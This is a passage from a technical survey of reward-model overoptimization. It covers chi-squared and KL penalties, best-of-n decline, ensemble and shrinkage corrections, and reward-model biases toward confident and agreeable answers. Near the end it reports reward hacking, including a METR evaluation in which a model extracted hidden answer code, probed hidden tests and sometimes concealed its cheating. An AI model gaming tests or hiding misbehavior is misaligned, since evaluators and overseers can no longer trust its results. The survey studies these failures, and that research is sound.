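A different kind of guarantee starts from how accurate the reward model is on the reference model's own responses. Suppose that its errors there have a root mean square of ε. For each response, let w be its probability under a new policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The new policy's average error is the average of w × error over the reference model's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most

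ε × √(average of w²).

The average of w², minus 1, is called the chi-squared divergence. It limits how much a policy's average reward can be overstated, which the KL divergence does not. For example, suppose a reward model is perfect except that it overrates one response by 100 points, and the reference model gives that response once in a million samples. The root mean square error is only 0.1. A policy that gives the response 1% of the time overstates its average reward by 1 point. Its KL divergence is small, at 0.08, but its chi-squared divergence is 100, and the resulting bound on the overstatement is almost exactly 1 point.

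Subtracting the bound from the average score gives a lower confidence bound for a whole policy. The policy with the highest lower bound falls short of any other policy by at most 2ε × √(average of w² for the other policy), by the argument used earlier for single actions. The guarantee is therefore useful if some good policy mostly gives responses that are fairly common under the reference model.

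The penalty also changes the form of the ideal policy. If developers maximize the average score minus β/2 times the average of w², the solution is

w = (score − c)/β

for scores above a cutoff c, and zero below it. With β = 1, an extra 10 points of score makes a response about 22,000 times as likely relative to others under a KL penalty. Under the chi-squared penalty, it adds only about 10 times the response's original probability.

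The same calculation shows why best-of-n can get worse as n grows. Best-of-n multiplies a response's original probability density by n × u^(n−1), where u is the share of possible responses that score lower. The square of this factor averages n²/(2n − 1), so the possible overstatement is about ε√(n/2). The table assumes that true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and that ε is 0.1.

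| n | Average quality of the best response | Largest possible average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 7.07 |

The benefit of more responses grows very slowly, while the worst-case harm grows with the square root of n. The worst case occurs when the errors are concentrated on a few rare responses that the reward model greatly overrates. With independent normal noise of the same size, the overstatement at n = 10,000 would be only about 0.04.

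*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes a 2025 analysis of best-of-n by Audrey Huang and colleagues. In that analysis, quality improves at first because the reward model is a good guide, but a large enough n produces unusual responses on which the reward model is unreliable. Huang and colleagues proposed selecting responses under a chi-squared penalty using rejection sampling, which accepts each sampled response with a probability proportional to its weight w. More samples then help the method reach a fixed target distribution instead of pushing it toward ever higher scores, so quality should not fall as n grows. According to Yu and colleagues, the method is statistically and computationally optimal if the reward model has a small mean squared error on the reference model's responses.

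Khalaf and colleagues (2025) used a KL penalty instead, along with a fast approximation that draws a Poisson-distributed number of responses and keeps the best. Yu and colleagues report that this improves little on ordinary best-of-n, probably because best-of-n already has a small KL divergence unless n is very large. At n = 512, the KL divergence is at most 5.2, while the chi-squared divergence can reach 255.

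They also criticize the chi-squared rule as too conservative in practice because it treats all rare responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. The rule prevented the decline at large n, but for most language models and reward models it hardly beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Adam Block worked on both papers.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

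Yu and colleagues instead lower the score of each response that looks unfamiliar. They adapted a method that encourages exploration in reinforcement learning by training a network to predict fixed features of the states an agent visits. The network predicts poorly in unfamiliar states, so the method uses its prediction error as a bonus for exploring. Yu and colleagues turned this bonus into a penalty, which they call caution.

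One method trains a second network to predict the features that a reward model computes in its first ten layers. It trains this network on up to 5,000 typical responses from the language model, without quality labels. When selecting a response, the method subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward.

The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the main reward model was a small model from OpenAssistant. The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They tested the method on new GSM8K problems, the harder MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

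| Test | Reward alone, best n | Reward alone, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 | Both, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

The combination greatly reduced overoptimization on GSM8K. The text reports a 15.5% improvement, but that figure compares the method's best accuracy at any n with the reward model's accuracy at n = 512. When both are measured at n = 512, the difference is 9.6 percentage points. Accuracy under the combined rule still fell 1.5 points from its peak, although the text describes the improvement as steady.

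On the other two tests, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and used the penalty alone, choosing the most typical response, so the penalty's benefit there did not come from correcting a useful reward estimate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model's top choices were almost always wrong.

In a problem about laundry, the reward model scored one response highest out of 1,000, although it halved the wrong person's laundry in a long explanation, reached the wrong answer and left out the required format for the final answer. The penalty moved it to 996th place. In another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. According to an appendix, most responses to easy problems contain the right answer, and the penalty at least filters out the badly formatted ones. Part of the gain may therefore come from checking the format, which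 a simple rule could do.

With the same penalty weight, accuracy at n = 512 was 81.0% when the predictor learned features from the reward model and 74.9% when it learned them from a random network. Low prediction error does not guarantee that a reward is reliable. A larger predictor reproduced the features more accurately but led to worse selections, because its error was also low on unfamiliar responses.

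Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified model. True value and error are both linear and normally distributed, and the error depends only on unfamiliar features that don't affect true value. If the error's variance is ρ² times that of true value, best-of-n achieves a fraction 1/√(1 + ρ²) of the best possible result. With equal variances this is 71%, as in the earlier shrinkage example, where the chosen response averaged 1.77 and the best averaged 2.51. With the caution penalty, the shortfall stays below a fixed amount as n grows, so the fraction approaches 100%.

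Best-of-n never gets worse with larger n in this model, so the theorem does not explain the decline in the experiments. The model also assumes that unfamiliar features never improve responses. If some did, the penalty would remove them along with the errors.

### A formula for the effective reward

All of these rules need a penalty strength, which developers usually set by trial and error. Hahami and colleagues derive one from the KL penalty's own β. They begin with a probability distribution p for the reward r of a single response, such as the scores from an ensemble. An imaginary adversary can replace p with any distribution Q, at a cost of β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The response's effective reward is the lowest value of

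average of r under Q + β × KL(Q, p).

To find it, let Z be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and let Q* be the distribution p × exp(−r/β)/Z, which gives more weight to low rewards. Taking the logarithm of Q*/p and solving for r gives

r = −β ln(Q*/p) − β ln Z.

Substituting this for r turns the adversary's total into

β × KL(Q, Q*) − β ln Z.

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the adversary chooses Q*. The effective reward is therefore

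−β ln(average of exp(−r/β)).

If r is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the average combines the exponents −(r − μ)²/(2σ²) and −r/β. Completing the square gives

−(r − μ + σ²/β)²/(2σ²) − μ/β + σ²/(2β²).

The first term belongs to another normal density, which integrates to 1. The average of exp(−r/β) is therefore exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and taking −β times its logarithm leaves

μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues tested, with λ equal to 1/(2β). For a response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is 0.125 at β = 1 and 1.25 at β = 0.1. A weaker KL penalty therefore requires more pessimism, because training can then move the language model further toward responses with overestimated rewards.

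The formula for normal distributions can fail badly for other distributions. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 3 and two score it 0.

| β | Exact effective reward | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −5.60 |

Both results approach the mean of 2.4 as β grows. As β approaches zero, the exact result approaches the lowest score, but the normal formula falls far below it. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal formula as a default for small ensembles, because a few scores provide little information about the distribution's shape.

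The formula depends on assuming an adversary. In a second derivation, Hahami and colleagues treat exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and average it over the uncertain reward. In the normal case this gives μ + σ²/(2β), which adds a bonus for uncertainty. A developer who trusts p and cares only about the average result needs neither correction, because the usual RLHF objective depends on the average reward, which is already μ. As Dawid argued, selection by itself is no reason to adjust a correct posterior mean. The pessimistic sign therefore has to be justified by doubts about p or by a special aversion to bad outcomes.

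Using one β for both purposes is also a choice. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty for leaving the reference model and the penalty on the adversary play different roles and need not be equal. The derivation shows what each ensemble rule assumes, but it is theoretical and does not establish that 1/(2β) works better than a tuned value. The variance must also track the reward model's actual errors. The usual training labels make this harder because they record only which response won, whether the preference was 51% or 99%.

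### Conservative training followed by new training

The guarantees for human comparisons cover a policy trained on a fixed dataset. Developers may then train it further on new responses scored by a reward model, and they might expect a more conservative starting point to make this safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* tested this idea with Qwen3-14B. The researchers trained three versions with DPO, each with a different value of β, which controls how closely the model stays to the reference model. They then trained each version further against the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, using accuracy on GSM8K as the true reward.

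To measure reward hacking, they divided the proxy reward and the accuracy each by its starting level, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and added up the positive differences over the run.

| β in the first stage | Damage score | Average disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The most conservative version had the highest damage score. The paper reports this as a statistically significant trend, but three values would come out in increasing order by chance one time in six. It also recommends a β of about 1.08, based on a three-parameter curve fitted to the three points. Such a curve can pass exactly through the points without being accurate anywhere else, as the paper partly acknowledges.

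The damage score itself may be misleading. For the least conservative version, the difference between the two rewards fell to about −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero could explain this, because the formula divides by the starting accuracy and adds only about 0.0000001 to avoid dividing by zero. A later accuracy of 36% would then give −3 million. The score counts negative differences as zero, so this version could look safe merely because it answered no test questions correctly at the start.

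The proposed explanation is that conservative training makes responses less varied, which leads the language model to produce responses that the reward models score unreliably. The paper's proof implies the opposite, that a larger β makes responses more varied. In the experiment, variety was almost the same at all three settings, and the most conservative version's responses were slightly closer to the reward models' training data. The KL penalty in the second stage also increased with β, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the first stage. The paper reports no repeated runs, although it recommends at least three for replications.

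Given these problems, the experiment provides little evidence that conservatism causes reward hacking. It does give reason to doubt the assumption it was designed to test, because staying close to a reference model in one stage does not correct the reward model used in the next.

New comparisons can correct a mistaken reward estimate. Zhu and colleagues note that developers who can still collect data should reverse the pessimistic rule and ask people to compare the pairs whose feature differences the existing comparisons cover worst. In their four-response example, that means comparing A with C or B with D. Both pairs differ in the first feature, so repeated comparisons would soon reveal the mistake about it.

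## One choice worked through under each correction

The corrections can lead to different choices, even between two responses. Suppose the true quality of responses to one prompt is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Response A is an ordinary answer that scores 2.0, with a noise of 0.5. Response B is unusual, so the reward model is less reliable on it. It scores 2.8, with a noise of 1.5.

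| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2.00 | 2.80 | B |
| Posterior mean | 0.80 × 2.0 = 1.60 | 0.308 × 2.8 = 0.86 | A |
| Lower confidence bound, λ = 0.5 | 2.0 − 0.25 = 1.75 | 2.8 − 0.75 = 2.05 | B |
| Lower confidence bound, λ = 1 | 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.50 | 2.8 − 1.5 = 1.30 | A |
| Variance penalty, β = 2 | 2.0 − 0.06 = 1.94 | 2.8 − 0.56 = 2.24 | B |
| Variance penalty, β = 1 | 2.0 − 0.125 = 1.875 | 2.8 − 1.125 = 1.675 | A |
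| Lowest of three scores, on average | 2.0 − 0.85 × 0.5 = 1.58 | 2.8 − 0.85 × 1.5 = 1.53 | A |

The posterior mean multiplies A's score by 1/(1 + 0.25) and B's by 1/(1 + 2.25). It requires a prior, but many priors lead to the same choice. With a prior mean of 0, A wins whenever the standard deviation of true quality is below about 2.2. With a standard deviation of 1, A wins whenever the prior mean is below 1.5. The forecasts are more sensitive to the prior than the choice is. Moving the prior mean from 0 to 1 raises A's forecast to 1.80 and B's to 1.55. If the original prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is right, choosing B lowers quality by 0.74 on average, although B is the better response about 22% of the time.

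The lower confidence bound needs no prior, but someone has to choose λ. Each unit of λ lowers A's bound by 0.5 and B's by 1.5, so A has the higher bound once λ exceeds 0.8. With normal noise, a bound at λ = 0.8 lies below the true value 79% of the time, so anyone who wants more certainty than that will choose A.

The variance penalty is the noise variance divided by 2β. The standard deviation of B's noise is three times that of A's, so B's penalty is nine times as large. A scores higher when β is below 1.25. The formula assumes normally distributed uncertainty and the imaginary adversary that Hahami and colleagues introduced. At β = 0.1 it gives B an effective reward of −8.45, which is not a forecast of B's actual reward.

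The last row assumes that the scores of three reward models scatter independently around 2.0 and 2.8 with the stated noise. Taking the lowest score then works like a λ of 0.85, just above the threshold, and a given set of three models picks A only slightly more than half the time. With five models, the equivalent λ is 1.16, and the rule picks A about six times in ten. Adding models therefore makes the rule more pessimistic, even if the noise in each score stays the same.

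### The same choice with equal noise

If both scores have a noise of 1, every rule picks B.

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2.00 | 2.80 |
| Posterior mean | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Lower confidence bound, λ = 1 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Variance penalty, β = 1 | 1.50 | 2.30 |
| Lowest of three scores, on average | 1.15 | 1.95 |

The pessimistic rules subtract the same amount from both scores, and shrinkage halves both, so the corrections change the forecast but not which option is chosen. Of these forecasts, only the posterior mean is right on average.

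A better forecast can still change the decision if the developer has a third option of known value. With a standard reply worth 1.5, raw scores favor B, but posterior means favor the standard reply. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study a similar choice, in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores better than the current one. Suppose that rewrites change accuracy by m on average, with variance τ², and that independent noise adds variance σ² to each measured gain. The posterior mean of a gain is positive only if the measured gain exceeds

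−m × σ²/τ².

Suppose rewrites lower accuracy by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 10 points. A new version should then measure at least 20 points better before it replaces the old one.

Equal shrinkage also affects RLHF, because training depends on how large the differences between scores are. With β = 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the reference model's odds of B over A by 2.2, while training on the posterior means multiplies them by only 1.5. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling β, but subtracting the same penalty from every score has no effect.

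### Corrections that grow with the number of candidates

A's posterior mean is 1.60 whether A competes with one other response or with 49. But a simultaneous 95% interval has to widen as candidates are added, so its lower end for A falls from 0.88 with two candidates to 0.60 with ten and 0.36 with fifty. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) explain in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that multilevel Bayesian models move the estimates toward each other, while classical corrections usually leave them in place and widen the intervals.

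The posterior mean and the simultaneous interval can both be right because they average over different repetitions. Suppose that 50 responses all have a true quality of 0 and their scores have a noise of 0.5. The highest score averages 1.12, and shrinkage with the prior above lowers it to 0.90, which is still 0.90 too high. The simultaneous interval contains the true value in at least 95% of repetitions, because its guarantee holds for any set of true qualities. But if true qualities follow the prior, 50 responses of equal quality almost never occur. The highest score then averages 2.5, and its posterior mean of 2.0 is correct on average.

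If the prior mean is uncertain, a Bayesian correction does depend on the other candidates, as in Senn's example of related drug compounds. An analyst who used only the winner's own estimate would then also have to account for its rank. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) examines this case.

The number of candidates also matters when they are several scores of one response, like Senn's ten averages from one treatment. A developer who scores B with ten reward models and reports only the highest score overstates B's average score by 2.3, and the overstatement grows with the number of models.

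### The KL penalty as Bayesian inference

RLHF already contains something that resembles a prior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) note in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if reward were the only objective, the best policy would give the single highest-scoring response every time, even if the reward were perfect and many other responses were nearly as good. The KL penalty prevents this collapse.

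Write π₀ for the reference model's probability of a response and r for its score, which this argument treats as the true reward. In these symbols, the ideal policy given earlier is

π* = π₀ × exp(r/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the form of Bayes's theorem, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood of the evidence. Solving for r, as in DPO, and substituting the result into the RLHF objective leaves

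β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy π, so maximizing the objective means bringing π as close as possible to the posterior π*. Statisticians call this variational inference. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) interprets β as setting how strong the evidence is, so the evidence is nearly certain when the penalty is weak and supports only a modest update when the penalty is strong.

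This inference treats the choice of response as uncertain and the reward as known, so the formula has no term for noise in the reward. Suppose that the reference model writes A once in 100 samples and B once in 1,000. With β = 1, the trained model writes A 4.5 times as often as B. A leads only because B is rarer in the reference model, and the formula makes no correction for B's unreliable score. If the reference model wrote both equally often, the trained model would favor B by 2.2 to 1, with the same noise in the scores. No value of β would reverse that preference, because β scales both scores by the same factor, whereas shrinkage keeps 80% of A's score and 31% of B's.

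Raising β also has opposite effects under the two kinds of correction. With B ten times rarer, the KL penalty alone favors A only if β is above 0.35, while the variance penalty favors A only if β is below 1.25.

A reference model indirectly determines a prior over true rewards. If people judged a large sample of its responses without error, their judgments would form the distribution that shrinkage needs. But the probability of a single response doesn't by itself indicate its quality, because an unusual response may be nonsense or an excellent solution that the model rarely finds. A developer who knows the quality distribution can use both priors by replacing the scores with 1.60 and 0.86 before applying the KL penalty. With the original frequencies and β = 1, the trained model then writes A about 21 times as often as B.

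Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they take the reward model as given and offer little guidance on choosing β. They also don't explain why the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. Normally distributed scores would produce this relationship, as in the earlier comparison with Gao and colleagues' curves.

### Learning a prior for rewards

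Two responses are too few to estimate how much true quality varies, just as 13 job-training sites were too few. Reward-modelling researchers have many prompts and responses from which to estimate this variation, but most have used priors for other quantities.

Yang and colleagues place a prior on the reward model's weights. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) places one on the calibration of a language model judge. For each set of grading criteria, it estimates a slope that measures how strongly the judge's scores follow human scores. It pools information across sets because five human-scored examples are too few for one set alone. If the slope is probably below about 0.3, the paper recommends investigating the judge's instructions instead of correcting its scores.

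Training algorithms often subtract the average reward for a prompt from each response's reward to make learning more stable, and several methods apply shrinkage to this average. *EBPO* (2026) estimates it partly from other prompts. If a model fails all four attempts at a problem, every reward equals the group's average of zero and the model learns nothing. If shrinkage raises the average to 0.1, say, each failure has a reward of −0.1 after the subtraction. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) proves that such an estimate has a lower squared error with at least three prompts, the same minimum as in Stein's theorem. But B stays ahead of A, because the same number is subtracted from the reward of every response to a prompt.

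*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) places a normal prior with mean zero on the quality of each response. A judge decides whether the response meets each criterion on a list, and a network predicts how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. A response of quality z meets a criterion of difficulty b with probability Φ(a(z − b)), where a measures that sharpness. The reward is the most probable z given the prior and all the verdicts. If a and the prior's standard deviation are both 1, a response that meets the only criterion on the list gets a reward of 0.21 if the criterion is easy (b = −1), 0.51 if it is average (b = 0) and 0.88 if it is hard (b = 1).

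A 4-billion-parameter language model trained with this method met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria across four data sets than one trained on a weighted sum of the verdicts. Each condition had only one training run. The network learns how verdicts depend on quality, but the prior is fixed in advance.

*SAGE* (2026) also estimates its prior from data, but the prior covers the gains from new prompts rather than responses. It fits one normal distribution to the effects of all the candidate prompts and shrinks the gain of each adopted prompt toward the mean. The noise was larger than the spread of true effects, so shrinkage removed more than half of a typical gain's distance from the mean. The uncorrected gains had compounded to 29.4%, which the paper calls too optimistic.

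### Scoring the winner again

A fresh score gives an unbiased forecast without requiring a prior. In the original example, a second, independent score for B would average only 0.86. It would change the choice only if it exceeded 4.0, which would happen about 3% of the time.

Researchers at Anthropic applied sample splitting to reward models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized language models against one reward model while checking them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the checking model's scores were lower. They warned that both reward models might fail in the same way. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) applies a similar test to best-of-n, choosing a response with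 one model and scoring it with another trained on different data.

The Anthropic team also collected new human comparisons of responses from the optimized models. People's ratings of these models did not match the reward models' predictions. The team then trained new reward models on a mixture of old and new comparisons. When the total number of comparisons was kept equal, people preferred the language model trained with the mixture. The new data therefore improved the choice as well as the forecast, but comparisons used for training are no longer an independent check.

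Hu and Tang tested fresh scoring in their self-improvement loops. When a loop reused the same 16 test questions at every step, its final score exceeded its accuracy on 600 unused questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 unused questions reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7 and used about a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. Shrinkage estimated from the loop's own scores removed most of the average excess, but it left errors of −8.5 to +5.8 points in particular settings, because every candidate's gain is measured against the current version's score and shares that score's error.

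Better forecasts did not lead to better final instructions. Choosing a rewrite on half the questions and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below the simple rule of keeping whichever version scored better (standard error 1.2). A rule with a prior from pilot runs ended 2.1 points below it (standard error 1.1). This may be because a current version with a lucky score is already hard to beat, which makes the simple rule more cautious than it looks.

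Other methods collect repeated scores from a judge. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of queries among responses, and *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) concentrates comparisons on the leading candidates.

### Statistical procedures and their counterparts

| Statistical procedure | Closest counterpart in reward modelling | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prior on true values | Fixed prior on response quality, or estimated prior on the gains from new prompts | The reference model in RLHF is a prior over responses instead |
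| Replication | New human comparisons of the optimized model's responses | Developers may then train on the new comparisons |
| Sample splitting | One reward model for choosing and another, trained on separate comparisons, for checking | The two models may share mistakes |
| Simultaneous bounds | Lower confidence bound or lowest ensemble score | The margin usually doesn't depend on the number of candidates |

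Making the margin depend on the number of candidates would often lead to worse choices. With 12,500 independent candidates, as many as Coste and colleagues used, a simultaneous 95% interval extends about 4.6 standard deviations to either side, which puts A's lower end at −0.3. A mediocre response with a score of 0.5 and noise of 0.1 has a lower end of 0.04, so it would be chosen over A even though its posterior mean is less than a third of A's.

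## Reward errors that are not noise

Every rule in the worked example uses the size of a score's noise to estimate how wrong the score might be. If every reward model makes the same mistake about a response, the noise can be small while the score is badly wrong.

### What averaging and disagreement leave out

Suppose an ensemble has k reward models. Model j gives a response the score

r + b + e_j,

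where r is the true value, b is the shared error, and e_j is the model's own noise, with variance σ². The average score is r + b plus the average noise, which has variance σ²/k. Adding models reduces the noise toward zero and leaves b unchanged.

Disagreement depends on how far each model's score is from the average score. Subtracting the average removes both the true reward r and the shared error b, which leaves model j's own noise e_j minus the average noise. The expected square of this difference is σ²(k − 1)/k, where k is the number of models and σ² is the variance of each model's noise. For five models with a noise variance of 1, this is 0.8, whether the shared error is 0 or 3.

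*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the shared error b, because raising the true reward r and lowering b by the same amount leaves every score unchanged. If all five models score a response at about 3, its true reward may be 3 with no shared error, or 0 with a shared error of 3.

The paper also calculates how many independent models an ensemble is equivalent to, by dividing the error variance of a typical member by the error variance of the ensemble's average score. If shared error and noise each have a variance of 1, four models are equivalent to 2/1.25, or 1.6, independent models, and no number of models is equivalent to more than 2. In an audit of real reward models, four were equivalent to about 1.5. The real figure may be higher, because the audit treated another learned model's scores as the true values, which made that model's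 own errors look like an error shared by all four.

### A third response

Suppose the choice between A and B also includes a response C, a long, flattering answer with a true value of 0. Every reward model overrates C by 3.5, so its score is 3.5, with a noise of only 0.3.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2.00 | 2.80 | 3.50 |
| Posterior mean | 1.60 | 0.86 | 3.21 |
| Lower confidence bound, λ = 1 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 3.20 |
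| Lowest of three scores, on average | 1.58 | 1.53 | 3.25 |

Every rule mistakenly picks C. The corrections favor it because the models give it similar scores. More pessimism widens C's lead, since each extra unit of λ lowers A's bound by 0.5 and C's by only 0.3. With a prior mean of 0, a narrower prior doesn't help either, because it shrinks A's estimate by a larger proportion than C's.

### Accurate models that mislead an optimizer

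Shared error can arise even when a model is accurate on past data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied organizations that fit a predictive model to past records, use it to choose a new policy, and use a model again to estimate the policy's benefit. In their sample of 55 papers on such policies from *Management Science*, 53 estimated the benefit this way, and 35 of those used the same model for both steps. The most common justification was that the model predicted accurately.

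Their first example has no noise and unlimited data. The benefit of a treatment rises linearly with the dose to 1 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst who has seen all doses equally often fits a straight line through zero. The line has a slope of 0.995 and an average squared error of only 0.003. It predicts that the highest dose is best, with a benefit of 0.995, but the true benefit at that dose is zero. Sample splitting doesn't help, because each half of the data gives the same line.

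The straight line has the wrong shape, so an analyst might switch to a more flexible model. Flexible models need regularization, a penalty that keeps them from fitting noise, but the second example shows that regularization can also create a shared error. Each refugee has a characteristic x, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each unit of x raises the outcome by 10 points at either of two locations, so it doesn't matter where anyone goes. In the past, almost everyone went to location 2.

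The model has one weight for x everywhere and another for an additional effect of x at location 2. The records from location 2 show that the two weights add up to 10, but there is too little data from location 1 to separate them. Ridge regression, a common form of regularization, penalizes the sum of the squared weights. Weights of 5 and 5 have a smaller sum of squares than 10 and 0, so the model splits the effect equally. It predicts correctly for location 2 but predicts only 5 points per unit of x for location 1.

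A refugee with x = −1 would have an outcome of −10 at either location, but the model predicts −5 at location 1. An optimizer therefore sends everyone with a negative x to location 1. Averaged over all refugees, the predicted outcome is 2 points too high. A new model trained on fresh records would split the weights the same way and predict the same false gain.

Ridge regression is a kind of shrinkage, equivalent to giving each weight a normal prior with mean zero. Under that prior, weights of 10 and 0 are as likely as 0 and 10, so 5 and 5 is right on average over all the possibilities, but it is wrong for these locations, and every copy of the model has the same error. In the four-response example from Zhu and colleagues, a similar gap in the data did harm only if one comparison went the wrong way, whereas the error here does not depend on bad luck.

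Bastani and colleagues prove that the prediction error can approach zero while the false gain remains. In their theorem, the share of people sent to location 1 shrinks as the data grow. If the share were fixed, enough data would separate the two weights.

They also simulated assigning refugees to 43 American locations, designing the simulation so that no reassignment could change the expected employment rate when every location was full. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and chose assignments for another 1,000. With boosted decision trees, the method from the original 2018 study of refugee matching, the estimated gain in employment was around 60%. Published estimates for real programs range from 22% to 75%.

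Some of this false gain was noise. When the researchers retrained the boosted trees on resampled data and used the new models to evaluate the assignments, the gain shrank but remained large. With the lasso, a more stable method, retraining did not reduce the false gain. The retrained models repeated the original model's mistakes, as the reward models do with response C.

The simulation does not show that real refugee matching fails. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated the 2018 assignments using the actual outcomes of refugees whom the agency happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them. The original model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points over an employment rate of 33.7%. Three estimates that used actual outcomes gave gains of 9.6, 10.8 and 14.2 points.

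Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not produce the original result. They suggest that regularization may have made their models underestimate the differences between locations, which would make the predicted gain too low. But the new estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the highest one runs from −0.4 to 28.8 points, so the predicted gain could also have been considerably too high. Regularization can therefore make the forecast too high or too low, and real outcomes are needed to determine which.

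### Mistakes that reward models share

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that then led a standard ranking. To test for length bias, they compared wrong answers to grade-school math problems with right answers of similar length and with padded versions of those right answers. The oldest model was much more likely to prefer the right answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

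All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer stated with doubt. Adding doubt to the right answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five also favored agreement with the user. On questions that a model otherwise got right, it preferred the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time.

An ensemble of these five models would cancel some of the length bias, because their length biases differ in direction. It would keep the biases toward confidence and agreement, which all five have. Three of the models share a training process, so the five may be more alike than a wider sample would be.

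Fein and colleagues tried to remove each bias by editing the reward model's internal activity. For length, they averaged the activity over long answers, subtracted the average for short ones, and removed activity in the resulting direction. This weakened the link between score and length, and a similar procedure reduced the bias against doubt. The method did not work for agreement, because removing the model's preference for answers that agree with wrong users also weakened its preference for answers that agree with users who are right.

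Removing one bias can also strengthen another in the trained language model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a reward model and subtracted points for each word fragment in a response. Responses became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Without the length penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. The researchers ran each setting four times, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes, though only for this language model and reward model.

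Groups of language model judges can also share mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* reports that in the four-judge experiment described earlier, the trained model had found faulty patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted. The list-shaped replies that Eisenstein and colleagues found are another error that averaging did not remove.

### Exploiting the grader

Developers can avoid some of these biases by replacing the reward model with a program that checks the result, such as software tests. The check usually returns the same verdict every time, so it has almost no noise, but it can still be wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check of the final answer gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score if both reach the right number. The survey also covers more direct exploits, in which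 a model rewrites the tests or tampers with the records that the grader reads.

In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

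| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The first estimate and the last differ by a factor of more than 20. The interval of 5 to 40 hours reflects statistical uncertainty when METR counts cheating as failure. More attempts at the same tasks would narrow the interval but would not remove the difference between the rows, because a working exploit passes the tests on every attempt. Shrinkage would treat those passes as reliable evidence of ability.

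METR usually counts cheating as failure, which depends on finding the cheating. Any cheating it missed would make the 11.3-hour estimate too high. METR also noted that the model sometimes concealed misbehavior, so the missed cases may not be a random sample. METR considered none of the three figures robust and instead relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of others.

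This was a test rather than training. If developers used the same tests as a reward, training would make successful exploits more common.

### Penalties for unfamiliar responses

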